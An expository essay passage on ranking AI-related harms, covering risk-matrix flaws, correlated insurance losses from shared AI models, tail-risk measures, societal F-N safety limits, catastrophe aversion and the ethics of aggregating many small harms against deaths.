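Suppose that a yearly chance above 50% counts as high, and so does a loss above $500 million. A risk is high overall if both its chance and its loss are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

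| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | $150 million | $90 million | Medium |
| Y | 40% | $350 million | $140 million | Low |
| Z | 15% | $600 million | $90 million | Medium |

Y has the largest expected loss but the lowest label. In all three cases, the chance (as a fraction) and the loss (in billions of dollars) add up to 0.75. For any set of risks that follows this rule, every risk labeled low has a larger expected loss than every risk labeled medium, so picking at random would work better than using the matrix. Cox concluded that matrices are least reliable when the more likely harms are milder, which is roughly the pattern when people compare common AI scams with rare AI disasters.

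More bands reduce the problem but do not remove it. For example, a matrix with three bands on each side could score frequency as 1 for harms that happen less than once a year, 2 for those that happen one to 100 times a year, and 3 for more frequent ones. It could score severity as 1 for losses below $1 million, 2 for losses up to $100 million, and 3 for larger ones. Multiplying the two scores gives harm B a 6 and harms A, C and D a 3 each, although their expected losses range from $100 million to $1.2 billion a year.

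Harm A's score also depends on what counts as one incident. If incidents are counted by gang, harm A is 100 thefts of $12 million each and scores 4. If the whole $1.2 billion annual loss counts as one incident, it scores 6, the same as harm B. The middle cell of this matrix covers expected losses from $1 million to $10 billion a year. Anyone who can choose a cell also knows a range for the frequency and a range for the loss, and reporting those ranges would give a decision-maker more information than the cell's label does.

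## Adding up losses that strike many people at once

Once a severity scale has put a value on each loss, the values can be added up. For harm C, the fault in a widely used AI model, the total is $400 million a year whether the 10,000 firms fail separately or together. An insurer would charge several times as much to cover them if they fail together. Some of the reasons for the higher price apply only to insurers, but others matter to anyone ranking harms.

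### One large loss or many moderate ones

Suppose an insurer sells each of the 10,000 firms a policy that pays up to $5 million. If one firm loses $500 million because an AI agent misprices its products, the insurer pays $5 million and the firm bears the rest. If a fault costs every firm $2 million, the insurer pays all $20 billion, because each loss is below the limit and the policies don't cap the number of firms that can claim at once.

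Insurers call it *accumulation* when one cause produces losses on many policies at the same time. They usually protect themselves by selling in different places and passing part of the risk to reinsurers. This works for storms, because a hurricane in Florida does not damage houses in Japan. A flaw in a popular AI model could cause losses in both countries on the same day, and reinsurers would receive claims from most of their customers at once. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, makes this comparison in a 2026 white paper.

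Kevin Kalinich of Aon described the same problem when he said that insurers could absorb one loss of $500 million but not a thousand losses at once. The Financial Times published the remark in November 2025, and both Tom's Hardware and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cite the newspaper as their source.

Kalinich was giving an opinion, and the number of losses cannot be the whole explanation. A thousand losses of $500,000 come to $500 million, which he thought the industry could absorb. The danger is that a single cause can produce a total with no obvious ceiling. Harm C's $20 billion is more than the roughly $16 billion that the reinsurer Munich Re estimates insurers worldwide collected in cyber premiums in 2025.

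### What correlation does to the total

The *standard deviation* measures how far a total typically strays from its average. Each firm in harm C has a 2% chance of losing $2 million, so its expected loss is $40,000 and its standard deviation is $2 million × √(0.02 × 0.98), or $280,000. *Correlation* measures how closely two firms' losses go together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always happen together. For n risks that each have a standard deviation of s, with the same correlation r between every pair:

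standard deviation of the total = s × √n × √(1 + (n − 1)r)

Each of the n risks has a variance of s², the square of its standard deviation. Each risk also adds r × s² to the variance of the total for each of the n − 1 others. The variance of the total is therefore n × s² × (1 + (n − 1)r), and its square root is the standard deviation, s × √n × √(1 + (n − 1)r). When the risks are independent, r is 0 and the standard deviation is s × √n.

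| Correlation between any two firms | Expected annual loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $400 million | $28 million |
| 0.01 | $400 million | $281 million |
| 0.1 | $400 million | $886 million |
| 1 (all fail together) | $400 million | $2.8 billion |

If failures at different firms have a correlation of 0.01, then when one firm has a failure, another's chance of having one rises from 2% to about 3%. That is almost impossible to notice in any two firms. But 10,000 firms form almost 50 million pairs, and together these correlations make the standard deviation of the total number of failures ten times as large as it would be if failures were independent.

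Selling more policies doesn't remove the risk from correlated losses. If firms' losses were independent, insuring a million firms would reduce the standard deviation from 7% of the expected loss to 0.7%. With a correlation of 0.01 between firms' losses, it stays at about 70% however many firms join.

Correlated losses therefore cost more to insure. Suppose an insurer wants enough money to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200. If the firms fail independently, it needs about $472 million, which is $72 million above its average claims. If they all fail together, it needs $20 billion. Investors who want 8% a year for putting the extra $19.6 billion at risk would add about $1.6 billion to the annual cost, four times the expected losses. The total of about $2 billion a year would put harm C above harm A, the automated scams, which cost a steady $1.2 billion.

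A government has less reason to count that extra cost, since it can borrow $20 billion and repay it over decades. But simultaneous failures can also make the harm worse. If one hospital's scheduling system fails, nearby hospitals can take some of its patients, unless their systems have failed too. Firms may also have to wait for the same few engineers. If these effects doubled each firm's loss to $4 million, harm C's expected cost would double to $800 million a year.

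Experience gives little warning of such a loss. An event with a 2% chance of happening each year has about a 50% chance of not happening at all in 34 years. For most of that time, an insurer that based its prices on its own past claims would probably conclude that harm C costs nothing.

### Measuring the worst years

The standard deviation describes harm C poorly, because the loss in any year is either nothing or $20 billion. Insurers often use an *exceedance curve*, which gives the chance that a year's losses will exceed any given amount. One version covers the largest event of the year, and another covers the total of all events. For harm B, the executive impersonations, the largest event is $5 million and the total is about $1 billion. For harm C, both are $20 billion in a year when it occurs.

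The industry commonly uses two numbers from the curve. The *probable maximum loss* is the amount that a year's losses have a small chosen chance, such as one in 200, of exceeding. The *tail value at risk* is the average loss over the worst years, such as the worst one in every 200.

The next table applies both of them to the four illustrative harms. It assumes that harm A is steady from year to year, that the frauds in harm B happen independently, and that each death in harm D, the mass-casualty attack, counts as $10 million.

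| Harm | Expected annual harm | Probable maximum loss, 1 in 200 | Tail value at risk, worst 1 in 200 | Tail value at risk, worst 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Automated scams | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| B. Executive impersonation | $1 billion | About $1.2 billion | About $1.2 billion | About $1.2 billion |
| C. Fault in a widely used model | $400 million | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
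| D. Mass-casualty attack | $100 million | $0 | $20 billion | $100 billion |

The probable maximum loss for harm D is zero because the attack is less likely than one in 200, although it would do $1 trillion of damage. With a one-in-40 standard, the probable maximum loss for harm C would also be zero, because its 2% chance is below the 2.5% cutoff. Its tail value at risk at that standard would still be $16 billion.

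Tail value at risk avoids this problem, but its rankings depend on how bad a year must be to count. Harms C and D tie when it averages the worst one in 200 years, but D is five times as large when it averages the worst one in 1,000. D's figures also depend directly on the yearly chance of the attack, which nobody can measure. If that chance were one in 100,000, both of D's figures would be a tenth as large. Neither measure treats 100,000 deaths in one attack as worse than the same number spread over many years, and whether to do so is a separate choice.

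### Building the curve from shared dependencies

For storms, modelers can start from a century of weather records. AI has no equivalent, so they build the curve from scenarios:

1. List the insured firms and what each depends on, such as AI models, cloud providers and security software.
2. List the events that could disable or corrupt each dependency, with a yearly chance for each.
3. Estimate what each event would cost every firm that relies on the dependency, then apply the policies' deductibles and limits.
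4. Simulate many thousands of years and record the largest event and the total loss in each.

For example, an insurer might have 800 customers that use AI: 500 use provider X, 200 use Y and 100 use Z. Each provider has a separate 2% yearly chance of a fault that costs each of its customers $2 million. With only three possible events, the insurer can calculate the curve without simulation.

| Loss in a year of at least | Chance, largest event only | Chance, all events together |
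|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| $400 million | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| $1 billion | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| $1.4 billion | None | 0.04% |

A loss of $1.4 billion or more requires X and Y to fail in the same year, which should happen about once in 2,500 years. But if X and Y rent computers in the same data center, and that data center has a 1% yearly chance of an outage that does the same damage, the yearly chance of such a loss rises to about 1 in 100. The firms and the providers' models are the same as before, so a modeler who did not know about the data center would underestimate this chance by a factor of about 25.

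Modelers also have trouble with the first step. CyberCube, which sells risk analysis to insurers, describes the difficulty in its 2026 report *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum). A scan from outside can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but it cannot easily show whether Claude is drafting emails or approving payments. Questionnaires help, but the answers quickly go out of date.

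Buying from several vendors may not help, because they may all have built their products on the same underlying model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about the models insurers use and suggests a way to measure the effect. Researchers could run the same portfolio and storms through one shared model and through several separately trained models, then compare how close together the errors are. Until someone does this, a shared model is only a reason to suspect correlation. Two firms can adapt the same model differently, and the same error may cost one of them nothing.

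Even losses from separate models may not be independent. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, reports on research in which the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses could spread between firms with different providers.

### Two real failures and an imagined worm

The best evidence on how losses accumulate comes from software failures that did not involve AI. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid destructive code in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. The malware, known as NotPetya, spread through the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine and wiped their computers around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

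Property Claim Services, which compiles insurance losses, estimated that insurers owed more than $3 billion, about 90% of it under policies that did not mention cyberattacks. The drug maker Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, and settled in 2024 after losing in two New Jersey courts.

Insurers call this hidden exposure "silent cyber". According to Leung and colleagues, it led Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, to require policies to state whether they cover cyber losses.

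NotPetya is an imperfect model for harm C. Merck's claim was about a seventh of the estimated damage, so a few very large losses made up much of the total. The White House also published no breakdown of its $10 billion estimate.

A closer precedent is the outage of July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, or about $44 million per affected company.

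Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that loss. CyberCube put the insured losses at up to $1.5 billion. Many policies pay for lost business only after a waiting period of eight hours or more, so firms that made repairs quickly had little to claim. A ranking based on insurance claims would have missed most of the harm.

These cases are weak evidence of how often such events happen. If an analyst counts two in ten years, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one every 40 years to seven every ten years. The count also depends on how large a failure has to be to qualify.

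Lloyd's has worked with researchers on disaster scenarios. In one from 2019, an email worm called Bashe locks the files of more than 600,000 businesses. The estimated damage is between $85 billion and $193 billion, of which insurers would cover $10 billion to $27 billion. At the high end, the average business loses about $320,000, which many could survive. In a 2023 scenario, an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years.

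The scenarios can help test whether an insurer could pay, but they are weak evidence for ranking harms because their results depend largely on assumptions about how far the worm spreads and how long the payments system stays down. The $3.5 trillion is also an estimate of lost economic output, so it can't be compared directly with the costs to companies in the Bashe scenario.

### What the AI evidence covers

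Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* in September 2026. According to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings* (2026), they read the policy documents that insurers file with US state regulators and sorted insurers into three groups. Some exclude AI losses, some explicitly cover them, and the largest group does neither. Whether insurers in that last group would pay depends on policy wording written before the question arose. RAND inferred the group's size by elimination, since insurers don't file documents saying they have no position.

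RAND also found that 599 (84%) of 713 public incidents involving generative AI concerned misinformation and deepfakes, while 150 of 249 lawsuits were about copyright or the way developers trained their models. Most of the incidents therefore look more like harms A and B than like harm C. But records of past incidents are poor evidence about accumulation, because they can't include disasters that have not happened yet.

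RAND describes several ways AI losses could accumulate. An attacker could find one trick that works on many AI systems, or a fault in one model could affect every customer that depends on it. AI could also make existing cyberattacks more effective. Finally, a court could rule that something thousands of companies already do with AI is illegal. Losses from such a ruling don't require any system to fail, and they may build up for years before anyone files a claim.

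CyberCube's report sorts AI losses into six families. The table gives an example of each from the report and adds one way similar losses could strike many firms at once.

| Family | Example | What could connect many losses |
|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure from how a model works | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books | A ruling against a common practice |
| Bad information | Deloitte's partial refund for a report with invented citations | Many firms relying on one faulty model |
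| Bad automated decisions | An Air Canada chatbot that offered a nonexistent refund | The same agent software at many firms |
| Physical harm | A $243 million verdict over a fatal Tesla crash | One defect across a fleet |
| Criminal use | The Arup video call | A self-spreading worm |
| Failure in the AI supply chain | The temporary withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 | Dependence on one provider |

The Fable case involved neither an attacker nor a fault. According to Laux and colleagues, Anthropic released the model in June 2026, the US government forced its withdrawal after three days, and it returned on July 1 with new safeguards. All the businesses that relied on it lost access at the same time, but few had come to depend on it in three days.

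The other five examples each involve one company's loss or liability, and none is close in scale to thousands of firms losing money on the same day. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, points out that CyberCube leaves its most practical page blank. That page is a grid of the six families against 11 types of policy, and each insurer has to work out for itself which combinations it covers.

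### Excluding the loss does not prevent it

Many insurers have responded by trying to avoid AI losses altogether. In January 2026, ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies. One exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO exclusions. RAND has no data on how many have adopted them, so the 80% figure indicates only how widely they could spread.

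These exclusions would have a limited effect on harm C. They apply to general liability policies, which mostly cover injury and damage to other people, while the firms in harm C lose their own money. Cyber policies are more likely to cover such losses. The insurer Chubb is more selective, according to Tom's Hardware, covering some AI incidents but excluding any event that could cause "widespread" incidents at the same time. A firm with such a policy might be covered if its own AI agent made a costly mistake, but not if a fault at its provider caused 10,000 firms to make the same mistake.

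This makes sense for the insurer, but it means harm C's $20 billion falls on the firms, at $2 million each. The harm is just as large, though a ranking based on insurance claims would now put it at zero.

In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it would lose business if insurers withdrew.

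Losing insurance can add to the damage. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly stopped offering cover. They cite as a precedent the period after the September 11 attacks, when the loss of terrorism insurance halted construction projects. The ratio of total to direct damage is speculative, but if it were even ten, harm C's $20 billion would become $200 billion, and its expected annual cost would rise from $400 million to $4 billion. Harm C would then rank above harm A without any tail measure.

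*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes that private insurers cover ordinary mistakes by AI agents and that a public or pooled fund cover failures that hit everyone at once. In its worked example, a failure that costs each customer $50,000 has a 1% chance of happening each year. Averaged over many years, this adds between $50 million and $5 billion a year to expected claims, depending on the number of customers. In the year of the failure, the payments would be 100 times as large, from $5 billion to $500 billion.

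### AI, uniformity and recovery

Some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Many of those giving the warnings have something to sell. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers AI cover, and CyberCube sells risk models. Gallagher Re produced its white paper with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, which launched an AI insurance product in January 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Insurers that exclude AI also have an interest in the warnings, since a frightening scenario helps them justify covering less.

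The warnings are also not fully independent. Kalinich and Romanosky are both Trout's co-authors, and Romanosky also co-wrote the RAND study. Agreement among Aon, RAND and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company should therefore count for less than if the three had worked separately.

A more substantial objection is that losses accumulate because many firms share something that can fail, whether or not AI is involved. An article in Actuarial Review, the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, explains that an attacker who breaches a shared host may be able to reach many companies' data and demand a ransom from all of them. It gives the example of a 2024 breach that affected at least 100 customers of the cloud company Snowflake. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage followed the same pattern, and AI played no part in either.

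On this view, the harm from a shared failure depends on how diverse and resilient the systems are. Macs and Linux computers kept working through the CrowdStrike outage. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million, while other U.S. airlines recovered much sooner from the same fault. After NotPetya, the shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network with the help of one server in Ghana, which had survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

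If the 10,000 firms in harm C divide evenly among ten independent providers, each with the same 2% yearly chance of a fault, one fault costs $2 billion instead of $20 billion. But some provider will have a fault in about 18% of years, and the expected yearly cost is still $400 million. If the firms instead keep a backup system that reduces each firm's loss from $2 million to $200,000, the worst year costs $2 billion and the expected yearly cost falls to $40 million. Diversity among providers therefore improves harm C's rank only on measures that give extra weight to the worst years, while resilience from backups improves it on every measure.

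The objection is right about what causes accumulation, but AI can add to it by making firms more alike. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their own products. If harm C's firms were spread in that proportion, with the three providers equal in size, a fault at one of them would cost about $5.3 billion. Such a fault would be less costly than harm C but three times as likely, happening in about 6% of years.

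AI can also help an attacker reach many victims who share no software flaw. In early 2026, a criminal with limited skills used AI tools to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that protect company networks, in at least 55 countries. According to Laux and colleagues, the attacker exploited no flaw in the product. The AI helped find devices with exposed controls, weak passwords and no second login check. The victims shared poor security practices, which a list of each firm's suppliers would not have revealed.

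An increase in ordinary attacks can look like accumulation on an insurer's books. If a new model doubled the success rate of every gang in harm A, losses would rise by $1.2 billion a year from a single cause. But the increase would arrive over months, so banks could adjust their fraud checks and insurers could raise prices at the next renewal, while neither could do anything about harm C on the day it happened.

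## Giving extra weight to rare disasters

Harm D, the mass-casualty attack, has the lowest expected annual harm of the four illustrative harms, at $100 million against $1.2 billion for harm A, the automated scams. Many people would reject a ranking that puts 100,000 deaths below a year of scam toll messages. They might think the estimate is too low, because the records behind such estimates seldom include the worst event. Or they might accept the estimate but believe that 100,000 deaths on one day are worse than the same number spread over centuries. Tail value at risk does not resolve either objection.

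### When past losses leave out the worst

In a *power law*, the chance that a loss is at least V is proportional to 1/Vᵇ, where b is a fixed number. A smaller b means a *heavier* tail, so huge losses are less rare. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimates b at 0.7, give or take 0.1, for the number of personal identities lost in a data breach. At 0.7, a breach ten times as large is only five times as rare. Breaches of one million to ten million identities therefore expose about twice as many identities in total as breaches of 100,000 to one million, and the total doubles again for breaches of ten million to 100 million.

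When losses in dollars follow the same pattern, past losses are a poor guide to future ones. Suppose a country has ten losses of at least $1 million a year and b is 0.7. On average, it will have a loss of at least $27 million every year, at least $720 million every ten years, and at least $19 billion every century. There is about a 90% chance that ten years of records include no loss as large as $19 billion, so an average calculated from them will usually leave such losses out. The average keeps rising as the records grow longer. Maillart and Sornette concluded that total losses grow faster than time. With b at 0.7, doubling the number of years multiplies the typical total by about 2.7.

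If b is 1 or less, a pure power law has no finite average. Real losses have an upper limit, so their average is finite, but it depends on that limit. In the example, the average loss is about $16 million if no loss can exceed $1 billion and about $71 million if the limit is $100 billion.

Later work differs on how the tail ends. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) reports that two curves fit the largest hacks since 2014 equally well: a power law that stops at a maximum size and a lognormal distribution, whose tail thins out faster. The estimated maximum is in the tens of billions of identities, and breaches of more than a billion have already happened. The study also found that the most extreme breaches were growing faster than the rest, so old records would understate the risk whichever curve is right. Both studies count identities, a poor measure of financial loss,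 since a leak of a billion email addresses may do less damage than ransomware in one hospital.

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) uses financial losses at single companies to estimate the chance of a $100 billion event. Insurers call a catastrophe a "cat", and "kittens" are the single-company losses, such as the Marriott and Capital One breaches, which probably used up $350 million and $400 million of insurance. The study found a power law plausible for kittens. There have been too few cats to test, so it assumes that both come from the same distribution.

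That assumption is doubtful. Marriott lost its own customers' data, while the CrowdStrike outage hit thousands of companies through software they shared, and one curve may not describe both kinds of event. The extrapolation is also long, since a $100 billion event is 250 times as large as a $400 million one. The larger event is about 48 times as rare if b is 0.7 and about 4,000 times as rare if b is 1.5.

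### One theft against a million complaints

On or about October 29, 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The theft was equal to 30% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025, which totaled $20.9 billion across more than a million complaints. Those losses had risen by 26% in a year (Help Net Security, 2026, *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*), and the Binance theft was about one and a half times as large as that increase. People aged 60 and over filed 201,000 of the complaints and lost nearly $7.75 billion, according to CyberScoop, so the theft was about four-fifths as large as their combined losses.

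This comparison makes the theft look relatively larger than it was, because Binance is a worldwide company and the FBI counts only the losses people report. The theft equals about 4% of the $148.2 billion that the Consumer Federation of America estimates Americans actually lost in 2025. According to *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* (Stone, 2026), Binance says it replaced about 95% of the stolen funds with company money, while most of the 201,000 older victims had no such reserve.

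The theft suggests that an average of past losses could understate harm B, the illustrative case of executive impersonation. If the sizes of such frauds are heavy-tailed, one theft as large as Binance's would equal more than six years of harm B at $1 billion a year, and an average from six years without such a theft would miss it.

### Limits on how often many people may die

Safety regulators have long had to decide how rare a large accident must be. Many of them use an *F-N curve*, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit line on the graph, and a site whose curve crosses the line is too dangerous. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a university textbook, gives the general form:

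F ≤ C / Nᵅ

C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the line is straight with a slope of −α. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, so one accident that kills 100 people weighs the same as 100 accidents that kill one person each. With a slope of −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times as rare, so the regulator gives large accidents extra weight.

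Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), fixed one point on such a line. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a risk of killing 50 or more people in one event as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from ministers' judgment that the risk from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, was just tolerable after improvements. HSE's later *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical hazards and has since been withdrawn, extended the point into a line with a slope of −1, making the limit 0.01/N a year for N or more deaths.

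The Dutch line is much steeper. For sites with hazardous substances, it allows accidents with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, at least 100 deaths once in 10 million years and at least 1,000 deaths once in a billion years, according to Provincie Zuid-Holland's guide *Handreiking externe veiligheid* (2024). The allowed yearly frequency of accidents with at least N deaths is therefore 0.001/N².

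| Deaths in one accident | HSE point, extended (0.01/N) | Dutch line (0.001/N²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |
| 100,000 or more (harm D) | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 10 trillion a year |

Harm D has an assumed 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, which is 1,000 times the British limit and a billion times the Dutch limit.

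Neither country meant its line for anything like harm D. HSE's criterion applies to a single major industrial activity, such as one company's chemical plant or one railway line that carries dangerous goods, and HSE warns that it may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Because the limit applies to each site separately, the total risk it allows grows with the number of sites. If 1,000 sites were each exactly on the extended British line, the rule would allow a combined 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 100,000 deaths, which is what harm D assumes. Whether harm D breaks the British rule depends on whether all use of AI counts as one site or as a thousand. It would break the Dutch rule either way, by a factor of a million if AI counts as a thousand sites.

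The Dutch line was never a hard legal limit, and its role has shrunk. Officials and citizens found the curve hard to relate to, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020). A law in force since January 2024 relies instead on "attention areas", zones around a site where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The line remains a reference value, and the province of South Holland still asks for the calculation where a building project might exceed it.

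Dutch policy has not been consistent about large death tolls either. *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy, points out that the chemical rules give extra weight to accidents that kill many people, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defenses count each death the same.

Limit lines are also flawed because they test each point on the curve and ignore the total. A plant whose only possible accident would kill 50 people once in 4,000 years fails the British test, although it would kill an average of one person every 80 years. A second plant could have an accident that kills one person every 200 years, one that kills ten every 2,000 years and one that kills 100 every 12,500 years. It stays below the extended line everywhere, yet it would kill an average of one person every 56 years.

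### The case for counting large disasters more

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define *catastrophe aversion* as preferring, among risks with the same expected number of deaths, the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. They discuss an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in which one problem has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, a second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and a third will certainly kill 200. Each has an expected toll of 200 deaths. Sunstein would deal with the first problem first, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

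Rare disasters get extra weight because a society normally recovers from a disaster with the people and institutions that survive it. If too few survive, the loss becomes permanent. Similarly, the US president and vice president fly separately because the country can replace one of them more easily than both.

The argument that a disaster could destroy the capacity to recover is strong for 200 million deaths but weaker for 100,000, which is about 0.03% of Americans. It would apply to harm D if the attack destroyed a city's hospitals or released a disease that kept spreading. But an analyst could count the later deaths this caused directly. If they doubled the toll, harm D's expected cost would rise to $200 million a year, without any extra weight for the disaster's size.

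HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* gives a more direct reason, quoting HSE guidance that judgments should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". This treats the size of an accident as bad in itself, in addition to the deaths it causes.

Deaths that happen together are not always worse, though. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each person has a one-in-four chance of dying however they divide themselves. If they each take a different aircraft, one will certainly die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that nobody dies and a one-in-four chance that they all die, leaving none of them to grieve. Schelling thought they should fly together.

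### The case against

Giving extra weight to deaths in large accidents means that more people die in total, although fewer die in large accidents. If a regulator counts each death in a large accident twice, it will pay up to $20 million to prevent one, but only $10 million to prevent a death in a small accident. A billion dollars prevents 50 expected deaths at $20 million each, but would prevent 100 at $10 million each. In guidance that has since been withdrawn, HSE acknowledged that research had questioned explicit aversion to scale, and preferred the expected number of deaths as its measure.

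Most people in surveys don't seem to want to give rare disasters extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 survey results on choices about lives. Thirteen point toward accepting catastrophes, three point toward aversion to them, and three are mixed. In one study of the London Underground, 67% of 222 people thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the reverse.

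These surveys are limited evidence about AI disasters. The questions were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Wording also changed the answers. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% preferred a certain outcome to a gamble when the question described the outcomes as lives saved, but 78% preferred the gamble when it described the same outcomes as deaths. The kind of accident may also matter, since a study of nuclear accidents found aversion to large disasters and one of road accidents did not.

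Some answers may also reflect fairness more than any view about disasters. In one study, 52 of 53 people gave 100 islanders an equal dose of a scarce serum, which left each with a 10% chance of dying, instead of giving half a double dose and the rest none. Both plans had an expected toll of ten deaths. The equal plan counts as slightly more catastrophic because its possible tolls are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths against 2.96. Nobody would notice that difference, so the participants were almost certainly choosing equal treatment.

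Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, objected to any formula based on the number of deaths. They argued that an accident also matters as a signal of future trouble. On that view, an AI-assisted attack that killed three people by a new method could deserve more attention than a familiar kind of accident that killed 300.

### How much weight would change the ranking

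A common formula counts N deaths in one accident as Nᵅ separate deaths. When α is above 1, large accidents get extra weight. The table applies this formula to harm D, assuming a 1 in 10,000 chance each year and a value of $10 million per life.

| α | What 100,000 deaths at once count as | Harm D's weighted cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84, from Rheinberger's road-safety survey | 16,000 deaths | $16 million |
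| 1, no extra weight | 100,000 deaths | $100 million |
| 1.22 | 1.3 million deaths | $1.3 billion |
| 2, as in the Dutch line | 10 billion deaths | $10 trillion |

Harm D ranks above harm A once α reaches about 1.22. At an α of 2, one attack would count as more deaths than there are people on Earth, and a government that took the result literally would spend about a third of American economic output each year to prevent it. The α of 0.84 comes from choices about a handful of road deaths, so it is no better a guide to an attack on this scale.

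The extra weight also multiplies a probability that nobody knows. The legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $336 quadrillion. If the yearly chance of extinction were one in a million, the expected cost would be $336 billion a year, more than all four illustrative harms together, but at one in a billion it would be $336 million, less than harm C.

The comparison depends just as much on the assumed chance of harm D. With no extra weight, harm D would match harm A if the yearly chance of the attack were about 1 in 830 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the chance were one in a million, α would have to be about 1.6 for the two to match. An analyst who has already raised the probability to allow for disasters missing from the records should be careful about also adding a weight for the same reason, because that would count the same worry twice.

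## Judging whether many small harms can outweigh one grave harm

Harm A, the automated scams, costs $1.2 billion a year, which equals 120 deaths at $10 million a life. Harm D, the mass-casualty attack, causes an expected ten deaths. Harm A therefore ranks higher on the dollar scale, but this ranking assumes that about 16,700 thefts of $600 are as bad as one death. Philosophers use the term *aggregation* for summing the smaller claims of many people to compare them with the larger claim of a few. They have argued about it for some fifty years, often using headaches as the small harm.

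### From one death to ten billion headaches

Norcross (1997) argued in *Comparing Harms* that if enough people had mild headaches, and killing one innocent person were the only way to stop the headaches, the killing would be permissible. Most people find this conclusion repellent. Norcross was defending consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its results are at least as good as those of any alternative.

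His main argument, often called the *spectrum argument*, moves down a scale of harms in small steps. A sprained ankle is worse than a mild headache, but almost everyone agrees that a billion headaches are worse than one sprain. In the same way, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. The steps below use invented numbers.

1. 100 cases of paralysis are worse than one death.
2. 10,000 lost hands are worse than 100 cases of paralysis.
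3. 1 million broken legs are worse than 10,000 lost hands.
4. 100 million sprained ankles are worse than 1 million broken legs.
5. 10 billion mild headaches are worse than 100 million sprained ankles.

Suppose that "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z. It follows that 10 billion headaches are worse than one death.

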